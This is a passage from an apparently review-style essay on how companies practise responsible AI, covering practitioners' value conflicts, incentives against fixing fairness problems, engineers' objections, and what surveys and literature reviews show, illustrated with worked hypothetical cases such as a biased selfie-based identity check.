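The measured gap is 4.4 percentage points, less than half the true gap of 10. The company has also recorded guesses about its users' ethnicity without asking them. It would do better to pay a few hundred volunteers from each group to test the product and state their own background. This costs money, and the volunteers may differ from people who would never give a company that information. But it removes much of the conflict, which suggests that some apparent conflicts between values are partly disagreements about budget.

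If nobody looks for a way to reconcile two conflicting values, the better-established one may take priority by default. A user researcher told Varanasi and Goyal that teams look at privacy before considering fairness or explainability, because everyone knows about privacy and has probably already done some of the work. In a company with a privacy department but no fairness department, a data scientist who wants to collect demographic data may therefore have to persuade a specialist whose job is to limit data collection.

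### One value, several readings

People can also agree that fairness matters most but mean different things by it. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The largest groups were six data scientists and six designers or user researchers. Participants reported that technical staff tended to judge fairness from a model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought more about the biases and harms that users would notice.

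A data scientist and a designer can disagree about whether a program is fair and both be reasonable. For example, a program that captions photographs might make mistakes on 5% of pictures of male doctors and 5% of pictures of female doctors, but get background details wrong for the men and call the women nurses. The data scientist is right that the error rates are equal, and the designer is right that the program insults women. If each thinks the other has misunderstood fairness, they may argue about the metric for weeks without discussing the captions.

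Other values cause similar conflicts. One user researcher in Varanasi and Goyal's study wanted to understand why a language model behaved as it did, but users wanted a simple explanation. Another team added many explanations to make its product transparent, then found that the explanations led people to trust it too much. A data scientist said colleagues were split about evenly over whether one set of values could cover all the organisation's products or each project needed its own.

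There is less evidence about lawyers. Only two of Varanasi and Goyal's participants had a legal background, and the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues listed no legal job titles. A lawyer might well read "transparency" as a notice that satisfies a regulation while a designer reads it as something a user understands, but these interviews do not establish how often that happens.

Varanasi and Goyal found that most tensions arose while people were still working out what a value meant, and that teams often abandoned the discussion as a result. This helps explain why adoption of a tool can stall even when nobody opposes it, because a team that never settles what "fair" means has no reason to prefer one of a toolkit's metrics to another.

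Some of the practitioners had found ways to compare their interpretations. One product manager used regular team meetings to have everyone examine what the model's false positives and false negatives would mean for particular uses. For each step in building the model, the product team set a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a specific guideline for implementing it. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through realistic cases.

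Others won agreement by adopting the engineers' way of thinking. A product manager began scoring features from 1 to 10, giving low scores to those without a fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another manager always showed engineers numbers but doubted that numbers were the best way to represent fairness. In the caption example, a score based on error rates would have got the engineers' attention but would not have reflected the insult.

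### Conviction against the assigned role

Sometimes a person knows what a value requires but has been told to do something else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), an early version of a 2023 journal article, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One was an engineer on a team that used computer vision to automate quality control. A prospective client asked the team to track garment workers and called the project "object tracking". The engineer watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client lost interest.

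The engineer's quiet delay, not a toolkit or audit, changed what developers built. It left no objection on record. The client could take the request to another firm, and the engineer's employer may not have learned why the project failed. Someone who wants to avoid a fairness test can use quiet delay just as effectively, so a company that relies on it cannot expect good results in general.

Open objections sometimes failed. One participant in Varanasi and Goyal's study worked for a company building a model to automate street lights. The team wanted to prioritize high-crime areas, where a blackout would be more dangerous. The client replied that vandals would damage the lights there again and create a backlog of repairs, and the team eventually stopped pressing the point. A research director at another company supported work on explainable AI but worried that it was "largely an exercise in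 persuasion", meant to make customers trust the software whether or not it deserved trust.

In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) also concluded that personal values influence developers' decisions, based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 people. They recruited largely through their own contacts and online forums, so the study is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

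### Who feels free to object

People's convictions don't affect a team's discussion if they keep quiet about them. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied 16 people in four existing groups: three teams at two technology companies and one group of activists. Each group played a card game for 90 minutes. Players matched a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or an event, such as a blind customer or a plague of locusts, and discussed what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one player separately and asked how the game differed from ethics discussions at work.

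Participants often held back disagreement at work. One woman had heard that she was "too negative" and was saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Another found it hard to criticise a new technology in a large online meeting while colleagues filled the chat with praise. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether she was mistaken instead. Participants also said they would not raise some subjects, such as the exploitation of workers, in front of managers.

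A manager's presence did not always silence people. Members of one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. That team gave ethical advice for a living, so criticism was part of its job.

Colleagues could also dismiss a concern as out of "scope" without disputing it. When someone raised the climate effects of large language models, others responded that the company had told them to use such models. Formal tools sometimes reinforced these limits. One participant described internal tools whose questions focused more on matters such as the use of protected demographic data than on a product's wider effects on society. A checklist can protect someone who raises a problem it lists, as practitioners in the earlier workshops hoped, but it can also make other problems seem irrelevant.

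These restraints were weaker during the game. One player told teammates about having worked on a robot that killed its operator, which the player had never mentioned before even though the team often discussed safety. But people could speak freely partly because the conversation had no consequences. A participant who had seen similar exercises said that people became defensive once the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help employees find out which colleagues share their concerns. The study did not follow any later projects, so it cannot show whether those colleagues went on to act together.

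### Whose job it is

Even people who agree about a harm may each expect someone else to deal with it. Widder and Nafus link this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody needs to understand the whole. For example, a developer can reuse a translation model without knowing how its makers collected the training text.

The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to apply the same division to ethics. A researcher who had devised a general method for improving models saw no concerns particular to that method. Someone who built machine translation demos expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility on the client who offered the service to the public. A user researcher thought an ethics assessment might benefit from someone who talked to customers, but left it to engineers because "it was not my role". Widder and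 Nafus thought people meant these as plain statements of fact, not excuses.

Within a company, responsible-AI work often fell to whoever cared most about it. One machine learning engineer told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues that she was frustrated when others dodged responsibility for fairness, but as a woman of colour she felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. A research scientist described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving the scientist to write up the principles. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they had not already got the answer in the first.

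Researchers have long complained that responsibility for harm is passed on or lost. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers who wanted to prevent harm still passed the main responsibility to users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment when several organisations contribute to a system, and *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility among roles and teams can leave no one answerable. The agreement among papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because some later work repeats findings from earlier interviews. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, cites Widder and Nafus for the point.

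*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023), a summary of the research, proposes three responses. Companies could state more clearly who does which ethical task, build closer relationships between the makers of different parts, or look for ways to solve problems without modular supply chains. Stating who does what is the easiest to put into a checklist, but it can miss harms that arise from combining parts.

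Suppose one supplier's software fails to detect 10% of faces from a particular group, and a second supplier's software fails to match 10% of the faces that reach it. Both suppliers meet a 10% limit on errors, but only 81% of people in the group (0.9 × 0.9) get through both steps, so almost one in five cannot use the finished product. Someone has to be responsible for testing the whole system as well as its parts.

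### Tactics for settling conflicts

Varanasi and Goyal identified ten activities that practitioners used to discuss values and reduce conflict. They call these "value levers".

| Difficulty | Activities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or inconsistent procedures | Certification by an outside body | A certifier brought legal, audit, business and AI staff together to choose values |
| A few people do most of the work | Role play, reviews of research, panels, visits to users | An engineer arranged visits to the communities in India that would use a health model |
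| Superficial discussion | Planned disagreement, model cards, visual tools | A user researcher had colleagues argue for the values of other roles, then agree on a short list |
| Disputes about how to carry out a decision | Sessions with an expert, users' stories, open discussion in a safe setting | An expert used a difficult case to help a team that disagreed about explanations |

The expert's case concerned a woman who had had a miscarriage. Even a clear explanation of why she was seeing content about babies could hurt her, so the team had to consider when to explain as well as how. An example like this can move an argument forward because people debate what to do for a particular person instead of the word "explainability", but it can also mislead them. The user researcher who had devised the planned disagreements often showed colleagues emotionally moving clips of users, and checked whether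 each story was representative because using an unusual one would be manipulative.

Some interviewees also attached fairness to something their company already required. One data scientist told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues that the company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. A teammate then suggested adding its questions to the privacy assessment that every team had to complete before a launch. This worked, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still doubted that it could last without more support from leaders. Everyone who described this tactic worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees, where a privacy procedure already existed.

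These accounts show that the tactics are possible, but not how often they succeed. In many cases the person who described an activity had also organised it, and the researchers did not examine the products that followed. Varanasi and Goyal say that practitioners had mostly discovered the tactics by luck.

### People who see nothing to discuss

All these tactics need people willing to take part. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied "non-champions", people with no strong motivation to work on responsible AI, in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. They first spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had created templates, workflows and training for its staff. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template. Another team filled in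 its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately said the project had none.

These observations come from one organisation, but they avoid the main weakness of interviews with volunteers because the researchers saw what people did when responsible AI was only one item in an ordinary meeting. The researchers suspect that familiar news stories about race and gender had led developers to think a project carried no risk if it had no obvious connection to either.

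They therefore tried showing developers less familiar stories about harms that their own systems might cause. In one example, an AI system that schedules repairs for an office building postpones maintenance on a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the disabled employee who depends on the lift gets trapped inside. The researchers call these "sticky stories" and designed them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. A language model starts from a description of the developer's system and combines types of harm with people the system might affect, including some that developers would easily overlook. It writes a story for each combination, rewrites the stories to be less predictable, and selects the most severe.

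To test the stories, the researchers advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general, so that people with little interest in ethics might apply. They received 291 responses, screened out people with a high interest in responsible AI, and got usable results from 29 participants. Each participant used questions from a Microsoft assessment template to look for harms in one of their own projects. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second task, which covered another type of harm, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either sticky stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

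| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Categories of harm found in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as the others and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for experience and performance on the first task. However, the ratio for new categories overstates the effect, because the sticky-story group had found fewer categories at first and so had more left to add. Over both tasks, its members found 2.2 categories on average, compared with 1.5 in the other group.

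The extra time is also hard to interpret because it includes time spent reading the stories and may partly reflect confusion. The researchers counted categories of harm without testing whether the harms were likely. Choosing the most severe stories could draw a team's attention to dramatic but rare events. The sticky stories scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones for relevance, and one participant called a story "a little far-fetched" before connecting it to a personal experience of harassment.

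Despite the screening, few participants were strongly opposed to responsible AI. The researchers classed only two of the 29 as resistant and five as champions. The rest were indifferent, followed company rules or knew little about the subject. One resistant participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and recorded no harms. After reading the stories, this person called one implausible but accepted that a tool could work less well on code by people who do not write in English. Both resistant participants happened to see sticky stories, so their responses can't be compared with those of resistant participants who saw other stories.

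Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories mostly described specific steps, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories reported a specific change. If the six replies are accurate, they show changes in practice, which few studies of these tools have recorded. But nobody checked the replies, and people who had changed nothing may have been less inclined to answer.

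### Whether teams should try to avoid conflict

Practitioners have good reasons to see conflict over values as a problem. When someone raises a new value late in a project, the team may have to collect data again and rebuild the model. Three of Varanasi and Goyal's participants said late additions had made their responsible-AI work less productive. Early agreement would also spare the few employees who now spend their own time persuading everyone else.

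But a team can seem to agree because some members stay silent, and a team that hears fewer objections will probably find fewer problems. Suppose each of five team members independently has a 20% chance of noticing a certain harm. If all five speak up, the team has a 67% chance of hearing about it. If only the two most senior members feel free to speak, the chance falls to 36%. In practice, people with similar training tend to miss the same things, so it helps to include people in different roles, even though they will disagree more often.

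Varanasi and Goyal blame the lack of an organised way to resolve conflicts, rather than the conflicts themselves. This seems right for disputes about what fairness means or how to balance it against privacy, because arguing can uncover facts the team needs. It is less convincing for disputes about whose job the work is, because these achieve little and a manager could end most of them by assigning the task and allowing time for it. None of these researchers compared the products of teams that argued openly with those of teams that agreed quickly, so the case for open disagreement rests on reasoning and participants' accounts.

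A team could keep the benefits of disagreement and limit delay by setting a decision date and naming who will decide. That person would write down the losing argument and what evidence would reopen the question. In the caption example, the team might release the program with equal error rates but agree to reconsider if testers found more than a few captions that described female doctors as nurses. The decision-maker would have to take the objection seriously, which is harder when a launch date or a bonus depends on rejecting it.

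## Interviews on profit, time and power

Even when everyone on a team accepts a fairness tool's result, a launch date or a bonus can keep them from acting on it. The team that finds a problem bears the burden of fixing it right away, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other departments and people outside the company. If managers promote people for launching products, anyone who delays a launch also risks missing a promotion.

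### A failed check on the way to release

Suppose a payments company is building a program that confirms new customers' identities by comparing a selfie with a passport photograph. The company expects 400,000 applicants in the first year, 80,000 of them with darker skin. Three weeks before the launch, a data scientist runs a fairness toolkit and finds that the program wrongly rejects 8% of applicants with darker skin and 3% of everyone else. The training data has too few photographs of people with darker skin. Collecting more and retraining the model would take eight weeks, delaying the launch by five.

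Reducing the rate of wrongful rejections from 8% to 3% would spare 4,000 people in the first year. Each rejection would have led to a $15 support call, and half of the people would have given up, costing the company $100 in revenue each. The company's lawyers also see a 5% chance of a $10 million scandal or lawsuit, which the fix would prevent.

| Effect of the fix | Value to the company | Who notices it | When |
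|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks of lost sales | −$500,000 | Product team | This quarter |
| New photographs | −$150,000 | Product team | This quarter |
| Fewer support calls | +$60,000 | Support department | Over the next year |
| Fewer lost customers | +$200,000 | Sales department | Over the next year |
| Lower risk of a scandal or lawsuit | +$500,000 | Company as a whole | Perhaps never |

The fix would leave the company $110,000 better off, not counting the trouble it would save customers. But the product team would pay the full $650,000 cost and get almost none of the benefit.

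The data scientist shows the result to the product manager, who agrees that it is serious but has promised executives a launch this quarter. They decide to record the gap in the model card and fix it in version 2. A responsible-AI adviser recommends a delay but cannot require one. The vice-president sees that the team ran the check, documented the result and made a plan, and approves the launch. Six months later, the product manager has been promoted and moved to another product, the company has merged the team with another, and nobody is working on the fix.

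The toolkit measured the gap correctly, and the model card described it accurately. The incentive mattered when the product manager had to decide whether to delay the launch and spend $150,000. A more sophisticated toolkit would not have changed that decision, though an earlier check might have. If the data scientist had found the gap eight weeks before the launch, the team would have had to pay only for the photographs to fix it.

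### What companies reward

People who work on ethics inside companies describe similar incentives. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", whose jobs included responsibility for ethics across several parts of the company. One said employees' incentives came from revenue, launches and clicks. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics owners, where people nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

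Many practitioners did responsible AI work without pay or credit. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them volunteered time for responsible AI outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers couldn't work out how to present it in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes risking their own careers, had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

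For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found that product teams were generally agreeable but resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. One director outside responsible AI said there had been no need to consult the company's fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards. Academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but the director denied ever noticing an ethical problem around a launch and said such issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

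Companies also set standards of evidence that make it easier to leave a product unchanged. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention. The intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature unrestricted than by restricting it, but never saw evidence that strong. Moss and Metcalf (2020) likewise found that companies' usual metrics often cannot measure what ethics owners achieve.

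Part of the difficulty is statistical. A company might restrict a feature for one million users and leave it unchanged for another million. If the share of users who click an advertisement falls from 50% to 49.5%, the company can be almost certain that the restriction caused it. If the number of users who come to serious harm falls from ten to five, the difference could easily be chance. The company then has firm evidence of a small commercial loss but only weak evidence that it has halved a serious harm.

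Fairness work often has no clear target. When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what threshold they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. A product manager with a fixed revenue target and no fixed fairness target has reason to put revenue first. Another interviewee said that teams often feared fairness changes would make their models less accurate, but that in practice the recommended changes had not made models worse.

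Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them early, but teams often waited until they had trained the model. Teams sometimes have a reason to wait. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies. One, who worked in finance, said that about 80% of the models people worked on were trials that never reached users. If a full review takes 20 hours, reviewing 100 such models at the start would take 2,000 hours, while reviewing only the 20 that survive would take 400. A company could instead ask a few questions at the start, such as whose photographs are in the data, and save the full review for models the team decides to release.

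### Teams that move or disappear

A promise to fix something in version 2 is unlikely to be kept if the people who made it have moved on. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Several others described frequent reorganisations. Reorganisations are especially hard on people who have no authority to require changes, because such people rely on personal relationships with engineers and managers.

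Sometimes a company breaks up its ethics team. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved people from the central team into product teams. Such a move could help or hurt. In the payments company, an adviser inside the product team might have noticed the shortage of photographs months earlier, but would probably have reported to the product manager who needed the launch.

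Responsible-technology jobs have also shifted from ethics towards compliance. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracked what All Tech Is Human calls the responsible-technology workforce. Ethics roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of those jobs in 2021 to 8% by 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew rapidly. These percentages alone cannot establish Donig's conclusion that the field has largely evaporated, because ethics jobs could shrink as a share without shrinking in number. For example, 580 ethics jobs would be 58% of 1,000 jobs in 2021 but 8% of 7,250 in 2025. The figures are better evidence that employers now want people who can meet specific requirements. A compliance officer may have more power than an ethicist to stop a launch, but less reason to raise a harm that no rule covers.

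General economic conditions also matter. Three of Wang and colleagues' participants said that hiring pauses had increased workloads, which made responsible-AI work easier to neglect. But seven cited other companies' mistreatment or removal of responsible-AI teams as a reason for their own employers to set themselves apart, so cuts at one company may strengthen the case for the work at another.

### The cost to the person who objects

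When nobody at a company has the authority to delay a launch, an individual has to ask for the delay and take the consequences. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because of this pressure. He expected that he would find a problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistle-blower without protection. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and cited Timnit Gebru, the Black computer scientist who had proposed the datasheet. Gebru left Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the environmental effects and biases of ever larger language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* describes the departure as a firing.

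Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed some of the people with the most to lose. It may also have attracted people with a grievance, and therefore cannot show how often speaking up harms a career.

Later interviews suggest that responsible-AI work still depends heavily on volunteers. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI, 16 of them at one large technology company. Only eight had the work in their official job descriptions. One interviewee said that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but did not include it in the company's formal objectives. Several doubted that they could keep going, and one said that repeatedly being refused resources hurt their self-esteem.

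Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies that these advocates used to win support. One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red, and explained how many people and how much time it would take to improve them. Others avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design or risks to the product. Advocates also settled for partial improvements. At the payments company, an advocate might propose launching on time but having a person check everyone the program rejects. If that meant 20,000 checks a year at $5 each, it would cost $100,000 instead of $650,000. Applicants with darker skin would still wait for a check more often than others, but far fewer of them would lose access to the service.

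Persuasion mattered less where the company had firm rules. One advocate described a review committee that could block products that fell below a minimum standard, and another said that policies reduced the need to argue for the work. A checklist or an audit probably has more influence when it is part of such a policy than when an advocate has to persuade each team to use it. The study did not test this, since it collected advocates' accounts and did not compare products from teams with and without a policy.

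### Whether engineers can get a problem fixed

Engineers might seem better able than ethics staff to insist on a change, because employers need their skills. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened when engineers tried. Between May and August 2022, the researchers surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, then interviewed 21 of them. The study was not limited to AI, and most interviewees worked outside the largest technology companies.

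| Concern | Proposed response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | Investigate it | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| Rounded map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance | Mark borderline properties for a further check | The client refused, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A workplace app would track employees on their own phones | Track them only on the work site | The manager shared the concern but said the change was too much work |
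| A virtual-reality product might exclude some users | Offer more skin colours and one-handed controls | The engineer heard that "nobody asked for it" |
| A research project would identify people by their faces | Check only whether two pictures show the same person | The project changed after the researcher argued that it lacked the staff for the harder task |
| A rushed update to hospital software could endanger patients | Refuse to work on it | Managers reconsidered whether they needed the update |

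The difficulty of the remedy does not explain these results. An engineer who had lost belongings in a flood proposed a "check further" answer for borderline properties. This seems like a modest change, but the client did not care. The crane company acted quickly because serious accidents had already made everyone nervous. The face-recognition researcher succeeded with an argument about staffing, which managers could accept whatever they thought about surveillance.

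Widder and colleagues found that concerns about a company's main purpose were harder to resolve than others. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the business itself and thought that raising this would amount to asking the founders to close the company. A fairness toolkit could help that company lend to men and women at equal rates, but it would not address the engineer's objection to the loans themselves.

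Engineers can also quit. Some who did saw their employers hire a replacement, while others believed their departure had ended a struggling project. Quitting is too risky for some. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie skilled workers to an employer, may have only a short time after quitting to find another job before they must leave the country. Others mentioned children, medical conditions and the fear of a bad reference.

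The researchers recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so the study cannot show how common these outcomes are. It also gives only the engineers' side, and a manager might have had good reasons unknown to the engineer. Unease seems to extend beyond people who volunteer for interviews. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers by Norwegian researchers, more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Their regret does not show that they objected at the time, or that anyone stopped them.

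More recent interviews with AI engineers describe a similar problem. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, call it "ethical awareness without ethical agency", because engineers recognised harms but could not prevent them. They identify five causes:

- Engineers whose work is far removed from users feel less responsible for the effects.
- Companies leave ethics to tools and checkboxes.
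- Leaders reward speed more than careful work.
- Commercial pressure gradually wears down people's motivation.
- Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements without the necessary training.

The study drew on interviews in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Vlasceanu and colleagues found the same pattern among all participants, whatever their experience or type of employer. This suggests that the obstacles described in 2019 have persisted through the arrival of generative AI and new laws, but the researchers plan to test the findings in a larger survey.

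Their claim that engineers already know about the risks calls for caution, because people may show awareness in an interview about ethics without thinking of the same risks at work. Nahar and colleagues found that responsible AI hardly came up in ordinary project meetings, whereas Boyd found that people readily raised ethical issues once an interviewer asked. One engineer told Vlasceanu and colleagues that all the concerns were valid but "none of them get raised", which would mean that some managers never get the chance to reject them.

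Vlasceanu and colleagues also conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem. That seems too strong, since they list a lack of training as one of its five causes. Training might help an engineer choose between two ways of reducing a gap in error rates. It would not give the data scientist at the payments company five more weeks, so training would probably achieve more if the company also changed its deadlines and rewards.

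### Start-ups and small organisations

The same delay can be much more serious for a small company. A start-up with enough money for 26 weeks would spend almost a third of it during an eight-week fix, whereas a company with 30 products could cover the delay with income from the other 29. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), by Hopkins and Booth, examines how limited resources make responsible development harder. Wang and colleagues cite it among several studies of the pressures on start-ups.

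Investors add to the pressure. People told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies often grow very large before they develop mature procedures, and may start to discuss ethics only once their survival seems secure. By then, the discussion tends to be about avoiding losses. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees recalled an employer that sold users' data to advertisers when it was desperate for income. This person thought almost anyone would do something uncomfortable if the alternative was closing the business.

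Small companies also have some advantages. A participant from a hiring company with fewer than 100 employees told Wang and colleagues that the company would not win customers unless underserved communities trusted it. A small company's leaders can change its priorities quickly if they agree. Two participants had used outside grants to pay for longer fairness projects, and a start-up may have more freedom when it isn't trying to raise money.

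Cost is a common complaint outside the United States as well. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people in Switzerland and held a workshop with 13 participants in 2024. Cost was the obstacle that came up most often. Organisations frequently had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated how long it would take, and meeting its requirements might make some projects less profitable. One interviewee said a manager determined to complete a project might look for ways around the checks. People also blamed a Swiss habit of waiting to see what others do, which uncertainty about future laws may have encouraged.

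Most of the Swiss interviewees worked directly on responsible AI, some of them for consultancies or a company that sells compliance services. They know the practical problems well, but these firms benefit if organisations spend more on responsible AI. The sample is also too small to compare large and small employers.

### When responsible AI pays

Commercial incentives can favor responsible AI. The fix was worth $110,000 to the payments company, so a chief executive who saw all the costs and benefits would have had a reason to approve it. Wang and colleagues asked their participants what had persuaded companies to devote more resources to responsible AI. The reasons were often commercial, and most of them could also persuade companies to devote fewer.

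| Reason to invest | How it helped | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | All 16 participants said that fear of it motivated companies | One company hid its work on responsible AI in case the press criticised it |
| Customers | A bank worried that people would stop trusting it | Customers' views mattered less in some industries than in finance and health care |
| Expected regulation | One financial company already followed stricter rules than the law required | Another participant saw a risk in doing more than the law required, because later rules might conflict with it |
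| Competition | Smaller companies could stand out without matching larger rivals' spending on generative AI | Nobody agreed on how much was enough, so a company could make a good impression with very little |

This is evidence that companies sometimes listen. Practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' earlier study had also found that they could get managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, learned of a problem. But Wang and colleagues looked for past successes, and they studied how much priority companies gave the work, not whether their products became fairer. A company can hire more staff and still release the same model. Even among these participants, ten of the 16 said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a useful product or financial success, and one doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts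 hurting their wallets".

A business case supports an ethical fix only when the company expects to gain more than it spends. If the payments company's lawyers put the chance of a scandal at 1% instead of 5%, the expected benefit of avoiding it falls from $500,000 to $100,000. The company would then take a net loss of $290,000 on the fix, although it would spare the same 4,000 people. The case is even weaker if those people have little money to spend, though losing access to a payment service may hurt them more. Wong and colleagues gave a similar warning about toolkits that present ethics as a way to reduce business risk.

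Metcalf and colleagues see a broader danger in making ethics fit the way companies already work. They argue that the industry could absorb it into three older commitments: meritocracy (the belief that the most talented people rise to the top), technological solutionism (the belief that technology can solve most problems) and market fundamentalism (trust in what the market rewards). One ethics owner told them that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". A company persuaded by that argument may fund work to prevent an expensive scandal, but it would still have no financial reason to prevent a harm that nobody will notice.

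Advocates still have good reason to make commercial arguments that are true. If talking about lost customers can prevent 4,000 wrongful rejections, an advocate should probably do so, even if the executive cares only about revenue. But the executive may come to expect such an argument every time, so advocates need another way to deal with harms that cost the company nothing.

Companies have tried changing the rules for launches. One of Wang and colleagues' participants used "time-boxes", in which a team delayed release by a fixed number of weeks and had to show that it was working on the problem. Teams accepted this more easily because they knew when the delay would end. But teams had to show only effort, and customers would gain nothing if the work failed. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues organised, several groups wanted people at different levels of a company to be able to veto a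 system.

The payments company could pay for the photographs from a central budget and move the product manager's target by five weeks. The manager would then lose nothing by agreeing to the fix, but executives would still have to think the fix was worth the money. Alternatively, the company could forbid launching any identity check that wrongly rejects more than 5% of people in any group. This rule would protect customers even when the fix was unprofitable, but executives could waive it for an important launch unless someone outside the company had the power to enforce it.

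## Surveys and literature reviews: how common the obstacles are and whether they are easing

Researchers can learn from interviews how a deadline or a missing budget stops a fix. To learn how many companies have the problem, and whether fewer have it than five years ago, they need surveys, which ask more people the same questions, or literature reviews, which combine many small studies.

For their 2026 review of industry practice, Deng and colleagues collected 161 peer-reviewed studies, dated 2019 to 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found no new ones. All nine reviewers had written such studies themselves, and five work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company publishes several of the best-known tools.

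| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some papers used more than one method, so they appear in more than one row. A few surveys had about 1,000 respondents, which raises the average above the size of most surveys.

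Most of the evidence comes from Western countries. Deng and colleagues report that 130 of the 161 papers (81%) included participants from the United States, 62 included participants from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Elsewhere in the review, they give much lower shares, 38.42% for the United States and 14.21% for the United Kingdom. These may describe the researchers instead, because American authors contributed to 73 papers and British authors to about 27, and dividing those numbers by 190 gives 38.42% and 14.21%.

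### What a count of papers measures

More than 120 of the papers, or about three-quarters, report that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training to do responsible-AI work well. More than 120 report that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 report that guidance was too abstract to apply to real projects. Many papers report several obstacles, and at least 81 must report both a lack of knowledge and low priority.

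These counts show that researchers keep finding the same problems, but they don't measure how common the problems are among companies. A paper counts once whether one participant mentioned an obstacle or all of them did. Suppose an obstacle affects only 5% of practitioners. A researcher who interviews 27 practitioners chosen at random has a 75% chance of meeting at least one who is affected (1 − 0.95²⁷). If all 161 studies used interviews like this and reported every obstacle that participants raised, about 120 of them would include this one.

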